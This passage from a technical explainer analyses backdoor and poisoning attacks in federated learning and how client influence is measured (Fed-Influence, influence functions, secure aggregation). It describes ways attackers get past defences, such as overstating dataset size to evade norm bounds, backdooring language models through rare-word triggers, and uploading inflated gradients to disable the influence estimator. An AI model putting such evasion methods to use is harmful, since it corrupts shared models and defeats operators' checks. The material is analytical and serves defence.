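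Repeated participation adds up in the same way. A client that moves a parameter by 0.01 per round moves it by 1.0 in 100 rounds if honest clients don't undo any of the change. Wen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 selected per round, and a norm bound. The attacker took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds of the first 500, and training ran for 2,000 rounds, so the attacker made 100 of the 20,000 contributions.

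One study compared the usual scaled attack with a new one that chooses its update by simulating what honest clients will do in the following rounds. On non-IID data, backdoor accuracy after the last malicious update averaged 48% for the usual attack and 74% for the new one over five runs. The gain was much smaller on a sentiment-analysis task, where the averages were 27% and 30%. An attacker with a single opportunity would have done much worse. Appearing in 100 of 500 rounds would require control of about two of the 100 clients, or of a very large number of devices if the clients were millions of phones.

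Dilution is least effective against behaviour that honest clients' updates don't counteract, because a small change can then survive and accumulate. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) reports that a backdoor tied to rare words reached nearly the same final accuracy with a norm bound as without one, unless the bound was tight enough to hurt ordinary performance.

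A norm bound works better against other backdoors, but often only partly. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a norm bound reduced the accuracy of three backdoors on Reddit comments to between 60% and 70%, and of a backdoor in a sentiment model to about 43%. These tests used small models and different numbers of attackers, so their percentages are not directly comparable. They all show that a bound weakens a scaled update, but they don't establish a value of M that would be safe in every system.

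### Claiming a larger dataset

The other way to gain influence is to overstate the size of the dataset. Suppose S clients hold equal datasets and one of them claims c times its true number of examples. Its share becomes

c / (c + S − 1).

In a round of 100 clients, c = 99 gives one client the 50% share from the earlier example, and c = 9,900 gives it about 99%, even if the client does not scale its update.

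Inflating the dataset size has an effect similar to scaling, but it takes weight away from the honest clients, whereas a scaled update leaves their shares unchanged and adds a large term to their contributions. With an inflated size, the new global model lies between the attacker's local model and the average of the honest ones. If the attacker's value for a parameter is 3.0 and the honest average is 2.05, an attacker's share of 50% gives 2.525, and a share of 99% gives 2.99. This effect does not depend on the honest updates cancelling, because it reduces their weight.

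A norm bound alone does not prevent a client from gaining influence by overstating the size of its dataset. An update of +1.0 satisfies a bound of M = 1 and would normally move the parameter by 0.01, but with a false share of 50% it moves the parameter by 0.5. A client can also scale its update up to the bound and then claim a large dataset.

The simplest remedy is to weight all clients equally, as Wen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues do for this reason. If honest clients hold very different amounts of data, the server can instead count each client's examples only up to a limit n_max. Suppose each of the 100 clients holds 100 examples and the limit is 200. The attacker's share is then at most 200 / (9,900 + 200), or just under 2%, however much data it claims. An honest client with 600 examples would also count as having 200, so the limit discards some useful information about who has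 more data.

The server needs both limits. If n_cap is the sum of the selected clients' dataset sizes after capping, the furthest one client can move the model directly in a round is

η · M · n_max / n_cap.

Secure aggregation makes these limits harder to enforce. If the server receives only sums, it can't measure an individual update or compare it with the claimed dataset size. It also can't rely on clients to shrink their own updates before encrypting them, because a malicious client won't. Each client would need to prove that its values lie within the limits without revealing them. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* pointed to cryptographic range proofs as a way to do this, but in 2019 researchers were still trying to make them efficient enough.

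## Influence defined by removing a client

Limits on update length and dataset size cap how far one client can directly move the model in a round. The client's effect over a whole training run can be smaller or larger than those direct moves suggest, because every round starts from the model the last one produced, and other clients may undo a change or build on it. To measure the whole effect, one can compare the trained model with the one the same training would have produced without the client. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (Xue, Niu and colleagues, 2020; published at AAAI 2021) turns this comparison into a measure called Fed-Influence.

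### The definition

For a client c and a round t, Fed-Influence on parameters (FIP) is

FIP = (global model after round t, trained without c) − (global model after round t, trained with c).

Training without c means leaving c out of every round for which the server selected it and raising the other clients' shares so that they again add up to one. FIP has one number for each of the d parameters. A client that pushed a parameter up has a negative FIP for that parameter, because the value would have been lower without the client.

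Suppose ten clients with equally sized datasets train a model with a single parameter x, which starts at 0. Client k's loss is ½(x − a_k)², so its optimum is a_k. Nine clients have an optimum of 0 and one odd client has an optimum of 10. In every round, each client takes one gradient step of size 0.5, which moves its copy of x halfway to its own optimum.

In round 1, the nine ordinary clients return 0 and the odd client returns 5, so the average is 0.5. Without the odd client it would have been 0, so the odd client's FIP is −0.5. In round 2, the ordinary clients start from 0.5 and return 0.25, the odd client returns 5.25, and the average is 0.75. Without the odd client, x would still be 0, so its FIP is −0.75. After round 3 it is −0.875, and it continues to approach −1. The model settles at x = 1, the average of the ten optima, where the odd client's large update cancels the nine small ones.

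### From single examples to whole clients

Fed-Influence adapts the leave-one-out test that Cook described for linear regression in 1977, in which one refits the model without a single observation and checks how much the result changes. Testing a thousand observations this way takes a thousand extra fits, but for linear regression a formula gives the same answers from the original fit. Influence functions, which Jaeckel and Hampel developed in the same decade, extend this shortcut to other models. One calculates how the fitted parameters respond to a tiny change in an observation's weight, then extrapolates to a weight of zero.

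Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this method to modern machine learning. For a model trained on n examples, their approximation is

parameters without the example − parameters with it ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · g.

Here g is the gradient of the example's loss, which measures how much that loss changes as the trained model's parameters change. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply the average loss curves around the trained parameters. An example has more influence if its gradient lies along a direction in which moving the parameters barely changes the other examples' losses.

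For the odd client at x = 1, n = 10, H = 1 and g = 1 − 10 = −9, so the formula gives −0.9, while the true value is −1. The estimate is too small in magnitude because removing a tenth of the training data is not a tiny change in weight.

Influence functions assume that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that training has reached the bottom. Neural networks meet neither condition. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) avoids both assumptions by defining an example's influence as the difference in parameters, after each step, between a training run with the example and one without it. This definition applies to any model at any point in training. FIP has the same form, with clients in place of examples and rounds in place of steps.

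In federated learning, defining influence by removing a client is more practical than defining it by removing an example. The server can't see individual examples, can't count on reaching a particular phone when it wants to, and can't ask phones for much extra computation. But it can include or exclude a whole client, and an attacker who compromises a phone also controls the whole client.

Adding up the influence of a client's examples would not reliably give the influence of the client. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) points out that a dataset may contain a cluster of similar examples, where removing any one would have little effect but removing all of them would change the model a great deal. One person's messages are probably such a cluster. In the paper's tests on simple classifiers, with groups of up to a quarter of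 the training data, the sum of the single-example estimates ranked the groups well but usually understated their effect. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) likewise treats the standard method's omission of interactions within a group as a basic limitation.

Xue and colleagues describe their work as the first on client-level influence in federated learning. That claim needs some qualification, because Wang, Dang and Zhou had already proposed, in *Measure Contribution of Participants in Federated Learning* (2019), deleting one party's data, retraining, and averaging the absolute changes in the model's predictions. They wanted to divide credit fairly among companies such as insurers. Absolute changes show how much the predictions moved but not in which direction. FIP keeps the direction, and Xue and colleagues define it after every round, even for a client that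 takes part in only some rounds.

### Influence on loss and accuracy

A list of millions of parameter changes is hard to interpret, so Xue and colleagues also convert FIP into single numbers. Adding FIP to the current global model gives the model without the client. One can test both models on the same data and subtract:

FIL = loss without the client − loss with the client,

FIA = accuracy without the client − accuracy with the client.

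Fed-Influence on loss (FIL) is the model's loss without a client minus its loss with the client, and Fed-Influence on accuracy (FIA) is the same difference in accuracy. If the loss would be 0.42 without a client and is 0.40 with it, FIL is +0.02. If accuracy would be 86% without the client and is 90% with it, FIA is −4 percentage points. The client is helping in both cases, so a valuable client has a high FIL and a low FIA. The same subtraction works for any other measure of performance.

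Other papers use different sign conventions. Koh and colleagues note that "influence" in statistics usually refers to adding weight to an observation, which reverses the sign. *Lazy But Effective* (Rokvic, Danassis and Faltings, 2025) counts influence as positive when data improve the model, which matches the sign of FIL but is the opposite of FIA. Readers therefore need to know the order of subtraction to interpret a claim that a client has "negative influence".

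The sign of FIL also depends on the test data. In the ten-client example, x settles at 1 with the odd client and at 0 without it.

| Test data resemble | Loss with the odd client | Loss without it | FIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine ordinary clients | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| The odd client | 40.5 | 50 | +9.5 |
| All ten clients equally | 4.5 | 5 | +0.5 |

FIP is −1 in all three rows. The odd client looks harmful to an operator who tests only on ordinary data, and very valuable to someone whose data resemble the odd client's. For the same reason, a client that plants a backdoor could have an FIL close to zero on a normal test set.

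### This round's influence and what earlier rounds left behind

Xue and colleagues split FIP into two parts. Combinatorial influence is the effect of removing the client from the current round's average while leaving earlier rounds unchanged. Sequential influence is the effect that the client's earlier contributions still have through the other clients, which began their local training from a model the client had helped to shape.

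The combinatorial part follows from the averaging rule. Let w_c be client c's local model, p its share, and A the average of the other local models, with their shares rescaled to add up to one. The new global model is then p · w_c + (1 − p) · A, and without c it would be A. The difference is

combinatorial influence = A − [p · w_c + (1 − p) · A] = p · (A − w_c).

A client's immediate influence is its share multiplied by the difference between its update and those of the other clients. If there is no difference, removing the client from the round changes nothing, however large its share. Model replacement enlarges the difference to make up for a small share.

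Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2022), in *SIFU*, a method for removing a client's contribution after training, use an equivalent expression for the length of this part:

p / (1 − p) × distance between the client's local model and the new global model.

In round 2 of the example, this gives 0.1/0.9 × 4.5 = 0.5, as expected. A client has its own local model and receives the new global one, so it can calculate this value if it knows its share. Fraboni and colleagues suggest this for systems that hide individual updates from the server. The method relies on the client to report honestly, so it is of little use against a malicious client.

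The sequential part is the difference between what the other clients return in the run without c and in the run with c. For the odd client, the two parts develop as follows.

| After round | x with the odd client | Combinatorial influence | Sequential influence | FIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.875 |
| Many | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

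By the end, half of the odd client's influence reaches the model through the ordinary clients' updates. If the server left the odd client out of the last round only, x would fall from 1 to 0.5 instead of 0. In *Split Federated Unlearning*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a variant of federated learning that divides each model between client and server. The gap between the runs with and without a client is a sum of the differences made in each round, each transformed by all later rounds. Removing a client's final update therefore does not, in general, recover the model that training without the client would have produced.

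Some methods deliberately use only the current round. *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) removes one client's update from a round's average and records the change in loss on a test set. A positive value means that the client was useful. This is a reasonable way to choose clients for the next round, but it does not measure the client's contributions in earlier rounds.

### Forgetting and growth

In the example, each round of local training halves any difference in starting point, so half of the old influence survives and the new combinatorial part comes on top:

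FIP now = r · FIP one round earlier + combinatorial influence now,

with r = 0.5. For the odd client, this gives 0.5 × (−0.5) − 0.5 = −0.75 in round 2. If it takes part in every round, the two terms reach a balance at −0.5 / (1 − r) = −1.

If the odd client takes part only in round 1, its combinatorial influence is −0.5 in that round and zero afterwards, so its FIP is −0.5, then −0.25, then −0.125. Ten rounds after the attack, its FIP is about −0.0005. The influence shrinks because the other clients' training overwrites the single contribution, which helps to dilute it.

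The value of r depends on the curvature of the other clients' losses. If the curvature is a constant h, each client's training multiplies a difference in starting point by (1 − ηh)^m, where η is the step size and m is the number of local steps. The example has η = 0.5, h = 1 and m = 1. A steeply curved loss pulls the runs with and without the client towards the same optimum, so the client's influence fades. If the loss is flat, h is 0 and r is 1, so a single contribution of −0.5 stays at −0.5 in all later rounds. The other clients' losses are nearly flat in parameters that matter only for a rare trigger phrase.

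Influence can also grow after the client has left. If the loss curves downwards, as it does near a maximum, h is negative and r is above 1, so two runs that start slightly apart move further apart. With r = 1.1, a single contribution of −0.5 becomes about −1.3 after ten more rounds. Steps that are too large have a similar effect because each one overshoots the optimum by more than the last. The difference between the runs then grows, and its sign may alternate.

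Real models have many parameters, so r becomes a matrix, and the same contribution can fade in some directions while it persists or grows in others. Fraboni and colleagues instead use a single factor to bound the total length of the gap. This factor is below 1 for strongly convex losses, equal to 1 for losses that are only convex, and above 1 for non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks. For non-convex losses, the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Because it is only an upper limit, it allows a single phone's contribution to outgrow its original size but doesn't show that this commonly happens. The attacks that wore off under honest training show that the effect on a model's behaviour often shrinks.

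### Share, update length and distance

Calculating FIP exactly requires retraining the whole model for each client. The obvious substitutes are simpler quantities the server already has, but each can be badly wrong.

A client's share doesn't measure how much it disagrees with the others. All ten clients in the example have a share of 10%, but the odd client's FIP approaches −1, while an ordinary client's approaches only +0.11, because x would settle at 10/9 instead of 1 without it. Koh and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a language dataset written by crowdworkers, where a worker's estimated influence was uncorrelated with the number of examples they had contributed. In a second dataset, which several automatic rules had labelled, a rule's influence did rise with the number of examples it labelled. Share may therefore be a fair guide to influence in some systems, but this needs to be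 checked.

The length of an update can be a misleading measure of a client's influence even within one round. Suppose training starts at x = 10 instead of 0. The odd client is already at its optimum, so its update is zero. The nine ordinary clients each send an update of −5, and the new average is 5.5. Without the odd client it would be 5. The odd client's FIP is therefore −0.5, the same as when it sent an update of +5, because including its zero update in the average reduces how far the model moves. An ordinary client's update is much longer, but its FIP is only about +0.06. A norm bound would not change the odd client's update here, because it is already zero.

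Distance from the other clients' average is a better guide, because it is one of the two factors in combinatorial influence. With equal shares, it correctly ranks the clients in a round by the size of their immediate effect, but it does not account for later rounds. Suppose x starts at 0 and the odd client takes part either only in round 1 or only in round 10. Its local model is 5 away from the others' average in both cases, but after round 10 its FIP is about −0.001 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. Hara and colleagues similarly observe that tools for finding abnormal examples do find them, but that an abnormal example does not necessarily have much influence on the trained model.

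### What "without the client" means

FIP compares an actual training run with a hypothetical one without the client, so its definition has to specify what else differs between the two. Xue and colleagues keep the starting model and the selection of the other clients the same. Neural networks trained from different random starting points usually end up with very different parameters, so comparing two such runs would show a large "influence" even for a client that had done almost nothing. Research on federated unlearning, which tries to remove a client's influence after training, often uses a looser standard. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), a survey, describes methods that aim for a model statistically indistinguishable from one trained without the client, which means comparing ranges of likely outcomes rather than two particular runs.

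Removing a client also requires a rule for handling its weight. Xue and colleagues distribute it among the remaining clients. Hara and colleagues, who work with single examples, treat the removed example's gradient as zero and still divide by the original number of examples. In the case where training starts at x = 10, the odd client's update is already zero, so under this second rule removing it from the first round changes nothing, and its influence is 0 instead of −0.5. If training continues, its influence approaches −1 under both rules.

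In a network of phones, a third answer is more realistic. If one phone had been switched off, the server would probably have selected another to fill the round. With equal shares, the immediate effect of replacing client c with client r is

p · (w_r − w_c).

In round 1 of the original example, replacing the odd client with another ordinary one changes x by −0.5. If the replacement also has an optimum of 10, the change is 0, and if its optimum is −10, the change is −1. Averaged over replacements that resemble the other clients, the change is p · (A − w_c), the same as for removal. FIP is therefore a sensible estimate of the average effect of replacing a client in a single round, but a particular replacement may have quite a different effect.

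Privacy researchers face the same choice. Differential privacy guarantees mathematically that one person's data can change the output of a computation only slightly, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) lists three versions of the change: removing a record, replacing it with a blank, and replacing it with any other record. For the same privacy setting, the guarantee for replacement with any other record is about twice as strong as the other two. In the example, replacing the odd client with its mirror image (−1) likewise has twice the effect of removing it (−0.5). *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) defines removal and replacement for all of a user's records at once, which corresponds more closely to a federated client. *Beyond Membership* (2025) warns against treating removal and replacement as interchangeable, because a guarantee about whether someone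 took part gives weaker protection to the data of a person who is known to have taken part.

For a group of hospitals, plain removal is usually the right comparison, since no other hospital is waiting to replace one that leaves. *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (2026) studied this situation by letting participants drop out of cross-silo training. Contribution scores could identify a participant whose data were very different from the rest.

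None of these versions isolates the effect of an attack. A compromised phone would otherwise have been honest, so the relevant comparison is with the same client behaving honestly. Koh and Liang make a similar comparison for single examples. They approximate the effect of altering an example as the influence of the altered version minus that of the original. Suppose the odd client's real data have an optimum of 4, and an attacker makes it train towards 10. With honest training x would have settled at 0.4, and with the attack it settles at 1. The attack's effect is 0.6, but the client's FIP is −1, because removing the client also removes the 0.4 that its real data would have contributed. To separate the attack's effect from that honest contribution, the server would need to know what the client would have sent without the attack.

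## Estimating influence without retraining

Calculating FIP exactly requires retraining the model once per client, each time without that client. With 100 clients and 2,000 rounds per run, that adds 200,000 rounds. The Japanese keyboard model described earlier had 8.5 million contributing devices and trained for 38 days, so retraining it once per device would take about 885,000 years if the runs were done one after another. The phones would also have to be available again in the same rounds with the same data. Xue and colleagues therefore estimate FIP during the original run, from information that the participating clients upload.

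### Carrying the estimate from round to round

The server can calculate the combinatorial part of FIP directly from the current round's local models. The sequential part is harder to calculate because it depends on what the other clients would have returned if they had started from a different global model.

Local training turns a starting model into a finished one. If the start moves slightly, the finished model moves roughly in proportion, which is a first-order Taylor approximation. One local step shows what the proportion is:

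new w = w − η · (gradient at w).

Suppose the start moves by a small vector v. The gradient then changes by about H · v, where H is the Hessian of the client's loss. The entry in row i and column j of the Hessian is the change in the gradient for parameter i per unit change in parameter j. After the step, the gap between the two versions of the model is therefore about

v − η · H · v = (I − ηH) · v,

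where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Each of the m local steps multiplies the gap by another such factor, with a new Hessian each time because the model has moved.

For a single parameter with constant curvature h, the product is the factor (1 − ηh)^m given earlier, which determines whether old influence fades, persists or grows.

Write e_t for the estimated FIP of client c after round t, and M_t for the average of these products over the other selected clients. The estimator is

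e_t = M_t · e_(t−1) + p · (A − w_c), with e_0 = 0.

In every round, the server does the following for each client c:

1. It takes the estimate from the previous round, which is zero at the start because both runs begin from the same model.
2. It passes this estimate through the local steps of each other selected client.
3. It averages the results, with the shares rescaled to add up to one.
4. It adds the combinatorial influence, which is zero if c did not take part.

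In the ten-client example, M_t is 0.5 and the recursion gives the exact values, −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875, because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere. In a neural network, the curvature varies. The estimator uses the curvature along the run that included the client, but the run without that client would have passed through other points. The approximation is therefore best for clients whose removal would hardly change the model, and about the worst for an attacker who has just replaced the global model.

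Working forwards means the server never has to contact a phone again to redo an old calculation. It also works when training has not converged, whereas classical influence functions, whose derivation *Under the Influence* (2026) repeats, require convergence.

### How the error can grow

Xue and colleagues prove a limit on the estimator's error under two assumptions. The curvature of the loss lies between two numbers, λ and Λ, in every direction, and the true FIP of every client is never longer than some length C. One local step then multiplies the length of a gap by at most

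α = max(|1 − ηλ|, |1 − ηΛ|),

and a whole round multiplies it by at most γ = α^m. After t rounds,

error ≤ (1 − γ^t) / (1 − γ) · o(C).

Here o(C) is a quantity that becomes negligible relative to C as C shrinks. The fraction is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(t−1), which arises because each round multiplies the existing error by at most γ and adds a new approximation error.

If γ is below 1, the sum does not exceed 1/(1 − γ) however long training lasts. A γ below 1 requires a strongly convex loss (λ > 0) and a step size below 2/Λ. If γ equals 1, the sum is t, so the limit rises in proportion to the number of rounds. This usually happens when the loss is convex but has some flat directions. If γ is above 1, the limit grows exponentially. This happens when the loss curves downwards somewhere or the steps are too large.

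| γ | Sum after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | 2,610 | about 790 billion |

Neural networks normally fall in the last row because their losses are not convex. For them, longer local training increases γ. If α is 1.01, γ is about 1.02 with two local steps and 1.82 with 60, which is one pass over 600 examples in batches of 10. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and without a value for o(C) nobody can use it to calculate the error for a particular model. But the explosion did occur in a small test network, where the estimated FIP for one layer rose sharply around round 125 and reached a length of about 10¹¹ by round 200.

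### Cutting off the past, layer by layer

The simplest way to stop the explosion is to drop the sequential part altogether and keep only p · (A − w_c). Xue and colleagues show that the error of this truncated estimator is at most

γ · C + o(C),

which does not depend on the number of rounds. It is a weak guarantee in the case that matters, however. An estimator that always answered zero would have an error of at most C, by the definition of C, and if γ is above 1 the limit for the truncated estimator is higher than that. The theorem rules out exponential error without showing that the truncated estimate is any better than no estimate.

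Full truncation also gives absent clients an estimated FIP of zero, even if they took part a round earlier, because they have no combinatorial influence in the current round. If the server selects 5 clients out of 100, this happens to the other 95. In the ten-client example, an odd client that took part only in round 1 would have an estimated FIP of −0.5 and then 0, while its true FIP would go from −0.5 to −0.25.

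As a compromise, Xue and colleagues propose layer-wise examination and truncation, which drops information from earlier rounds only where it seems to cause problems. They treat each layer's weights and biases as separate blocks and ignore the Hessian entries that connect different blocks, so each block has its own recursion. A network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers has eight blocks. In each round, the server multiplies each block's estimate by that block's M_t. If this makes the estimate longer, the server uses the truncated version for that block from then on. In the small test network, only one block, in the first fully connected layer, needed truncation, so the other seven still held a record of absent clients.

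Growth in the estimate's length proves that γ is above 1 for that block, but γ can also be above 1 without such growth, because the estimate may not yet point in a direction that expands. For non-IID data, Xue and colleagues recommend running the check separately for each client whose local steps the estimate passes through, and dropping only the contributions that grow.

The check cannot distinguish a growing error from a growing influence. If later training amplifies a client's early contribution, the rule deletes that contribution from the estimate just as it starts to matter more. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a stable estimate, but the method is likely to understate some clients' long-term effects.

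### Replacing the Hessian with sampled gradients

The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has 10¹² entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each, and the recursion needs a new one for every local step of every selected client. Xue and colleagues replace the Hessian with a matrix computed from ordinary gradients. At each local step, a client picks 50 of its examples at random, calculates the gradient g of the loss on each, and uploads these gradients. The replacement is the average of the matrices g · gᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of g.

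The server never has to build even this matrix. To multiply g · gᵀ by a vector σ, it can first calculate the single number gᵀσ and then scale g by it. With g = (1, 2) and σ = (3, −1), that number is 3 − 2 = 1 and the result is (1, 2), the same as multiplying by the full two-by-two matrix. The server sets σ to the previous estimate and repeats

σ ← σ − (η/50) · Σ g · (gᵀσ)

once per local step, always working with vectors of length d. The table compares the extra costs that Xue and colleagues give for this method with those of two direct implementations, where n is the number of examples a client holds.

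| Method | Server's extra work | Each client's extra work | Each client's extra upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients multiply their own Hessians | N²d² | m(nd² + d³) | d² |
| Clients upload their Hessians | N²md² | mnd² | md² |
| Clients upload sampled gradients | 50 · N²md | 0 | 50 · md |

The saving over the alternatives is enormous, but Xue and colleagues are wrong to call the communication overhead slight. An ordinary update consists of d numbers. The extra upload is m × 50 gradients of the same length, which was 100 to 250 times the model's size in their experiments. A phone training a model of a million parameters would normally send 4 megabytes per round and would now send between 400 megabytes and a gigabyte more. With 60 local steps, the extra upload would be 12 gigabytes. The estimate of zero extra work for the client is also optimistic, because training software normally computes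 the average gradient of a batch directly and needs extra work to keep the gradients of single examples separate.

The server has to store an estimate of length d for every client it tracks. For a model with a million parameters, this would take 34 terabytes for 8.5 million phones but only 40 megabytes for ten hospitals.

The substitution also introduces a statistical bias. The Fisher information can be written as an average of g · gᵀ or as an average Hessian, and the two are equal when the labels are drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. Xue and colleagues use the actual training labels instead and argue that the difference vanishes as the model approaches the true distribution of the data. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig had already disputed this kind of argument in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019). They show that the version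 with training labels, called the empirical Fisher, does not generally capture curvature, even in simple linear regression, and that the conditions under which it would are unlikely to hold in practice. They do not deny that methods built on it often work, but they reject the usual explanation. According to *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024), researchers know about the bias and use the approximation anyway because it is convenient.

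The estimator can go wrong in the ten-client example, where the true curvature is 1 everywhere. In round 2, the ordinary clients start from x = 0.5 with a gradient of 0.5, so the squared gradient is 0.25. The estimator would then use a factor of 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875 instead of 0.5, and put the odd client's FIP at −0.94 when the true value is −0.75. The estimate recovers later only because the squared gradient at x = 1 happens to be 1.

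The matrix g · gᵀ can't represent downward curvature, because vᵀ(g · gᵀ)v = (gᵀv)², which is never negative. With this substitute, the estimate can grow only if the steps are too large, so the growth check can't detect the downward curvature that makes neural networks difficult.

### The experiments

Xue and colleagues tested the estimator in three settings, checking its estimates against exact retraining. FEMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer.

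| Model and data | Clients | Rounds | Local steps | Correlation of estimated with exact FIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, synthetic non-IID data | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Convolutional network without activation functions, FEMNIST dealt out evenly (IID) | 50 | 500 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Convolutional network, non-IID FEMNIST | 100 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.62 |

The correlations are for the last round. The researchers calculated FIL from the estimated FIP of 200 randomly chosen clients in the first setting and of every client in the two FEMNIST settings.

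The layer-wise check never triggered for logistic regression, which has a convex loss. The estimate exploded only for the network without activation functions. Xue and colleagues attribute this to an excessive step size, since such a network computes a linear function. Non-convexity may also contribute, because the loss of stacked linear layers is convex in each layer's weights separately but not in all of them together. For one random client in this setting, the FIP error rose sharply at about round 120 without the layer-wise check but stayed under control with it. With the check in place, replacing the Hessian with sampled gradients added only a little error.

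The last setting is the closest to practice, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The full Hessian did not fit on the researchers' machine, so they could not measure how much accuracy they lost there by sampling gradients. With a correlation of 0.62, a linear fit to the estimates would explain about 38% of the variation in exact FIL. This is enough to pick out a group of clients that are mostly helpful or mostly harmful, but not enough to rely on any one client's score. Correlation also ignores scale, so even a high value would not show that the estimates are the right size. The comparisons are between versions of the estimator, so they do not show whether a method that needs much less computation, such as adding up each client's combinatorial influence over the rounds, would have done as well.

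The researchers then used the estimates to choose clients to remove partway through training, and continued training the current model without them. Removing the most valuable clients hurt the final model, removing the least valuable ones improved it, and random removal fell in between. In the logistic regression, dropping 30% of the clients at round 700 raised the final accuracy from 53.86% to 55.66%. In the ordinary convolutional network, dropping 5% at round 1,500 raised it from 76.10% to 76.50%.

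The ordering is good evidence that the estimates are informative. But the gains are small, and the researchers tried several fractions of clients, so some of the improvement may come from choosing a favourable fraction. If they used the same test data to rank the clients and score the final model, that would also inflate the gains.

Xue and colleagues did not test a malicious client. Their low-value clients had trained as instructed, but on unhelpful data. A poisoner that scales up its update makes C large, and the Taylor approximation is least reliable when C is large. A backdoor may also leave FIL close to zero.

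A malicious client could also lie about its sampled gradients. This would affect every other client's estimate but not its own, because M_t leaves out the client being measured. If it uploads zeros, its term does not reduce the other clients' past influence. If it uploads very large gradients, it can make the other clients' estimates grow and trigger the permanent cut-off in every layer. Two malicious clients could each trigger the cut-off for the other, and the server would then assign each of them an estimate of zero in every round it sat out. The finer version of the check would limit the damage, since it drops only the contribution of the client whose gradients cause the growth.

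### The conflict with secure aggregation

Fed-Influence requires the server to see each client's local model and sampled gradients. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this, so a system cannot run both in their standard forms.

The sampled gradients reveal more than an ordinary update because each comes from a single example. In logistic regression, the gradient for one class's weights is the prediction error times the input, and the gradient for that class's bias is the prediction error alone. If the input is (0.2, 0.9) and the error is −0.3, the client uploads −0.06 and −0.27 for the weights and −0.3 for the bias, and the server recovers the input exactly by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient. For a logistic regression with a bias term, uploading these gradients therefore amounts to uploading the data. Xue and colleagues claim that their method strictly respects the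 principles of federated learning and reveals no private data, but this is true only in the narrow sense that clients do not upload the raw data themselves. Reconstruction from a deep network is harder, but researchers have demonstrated it too.

In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) describe what can still be measured when a group of organisations trains a model together under secure aggregation. The server knows the global model before and after the round. Client c also knows its own update, so only it can calculate the model with its update removed and the model with only its update added. Leave-one-out therefore requires each client to evaluate itself, and a client can report a better score than the one it calculated. The formula from Fraboni and colleagues that lets a client calculate its own immediate influence has the same weakness.

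Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two scores, one of which, Everybody-Else, measures client c's influence without relying on c's own report. Every other client compares the new global model with a model that contains only its own update. It also compares a model that leaves out its own update with the global model from before the round. Client c contributes to all of these differences, while each other client is missing from some, so the average reflects c more than anyone else. The score covers a single round. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also assume that clients train honestly and do not collude, which suits companies competing for a reward but excludes most poisoning attacks.

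Another approach keeps secure aggregation but uses it to compute more sums. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) estimates a client's update by averaging several sums over random groups that include the client and subtracting the average of several sums over random groups that do not. The other clients' updates cancel out on average. With ten clients, five others in each group and 20 sums of each kind, the variance of the remaining noise is about a quarter of the variance among the other clients' updates.

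They use this to find out which clients fine-tuned a language model on watermarked documents without permission, and report identifying all of them within five rounds with no false accusations. In one of their comparisons, testing each client's model for the watermark wrongly flagged more than 57% of innocent clients, even with full access to the individual updates. This is an example of sequential influence, because the global model had already absorbed the watermark from other clients in earlier rounds. Subtracting the global model's score removed most of this effect.

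Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much one such estimate reveals about a client's update, and the limit tightens as the groups grow. But ten independent sums over known groups are enough to solve for ten unknown updates exactly. A server that keeps all the sums could therefore recover every update, so the method protects privacy only if the server chooses not to do this.

The remaining option is to measure only groups of clients. In *Transparent Contribution Evaluation for Secure Federated Learning on Blockchain* (2021), the clients agree in advance on a random seed, a group size and a scoring function, and submit them to a blockchain. The protocol then uses the seed to group the clients, applies secure aggregation within each group and calculates scores from the group models. Larger groups give more privacy but less information about each member. If the odd client in the ten-client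 example shared a group with four ordinary ones, the group models would show that the group was pulling x upwards, but not which client was responsible.

### Later estimators

In Fed-Influence, Xue and colleagues track the influence of a whole client through the rounds, using the recursion above. They never calculate the influence of individual examples, although two surveys, *Towards Interpretable Federated Learning* (2023) and *Advances and Open Challenges in Federated Foundation Models* (2024), describe the method as adding up the influence of each of a client's examples.

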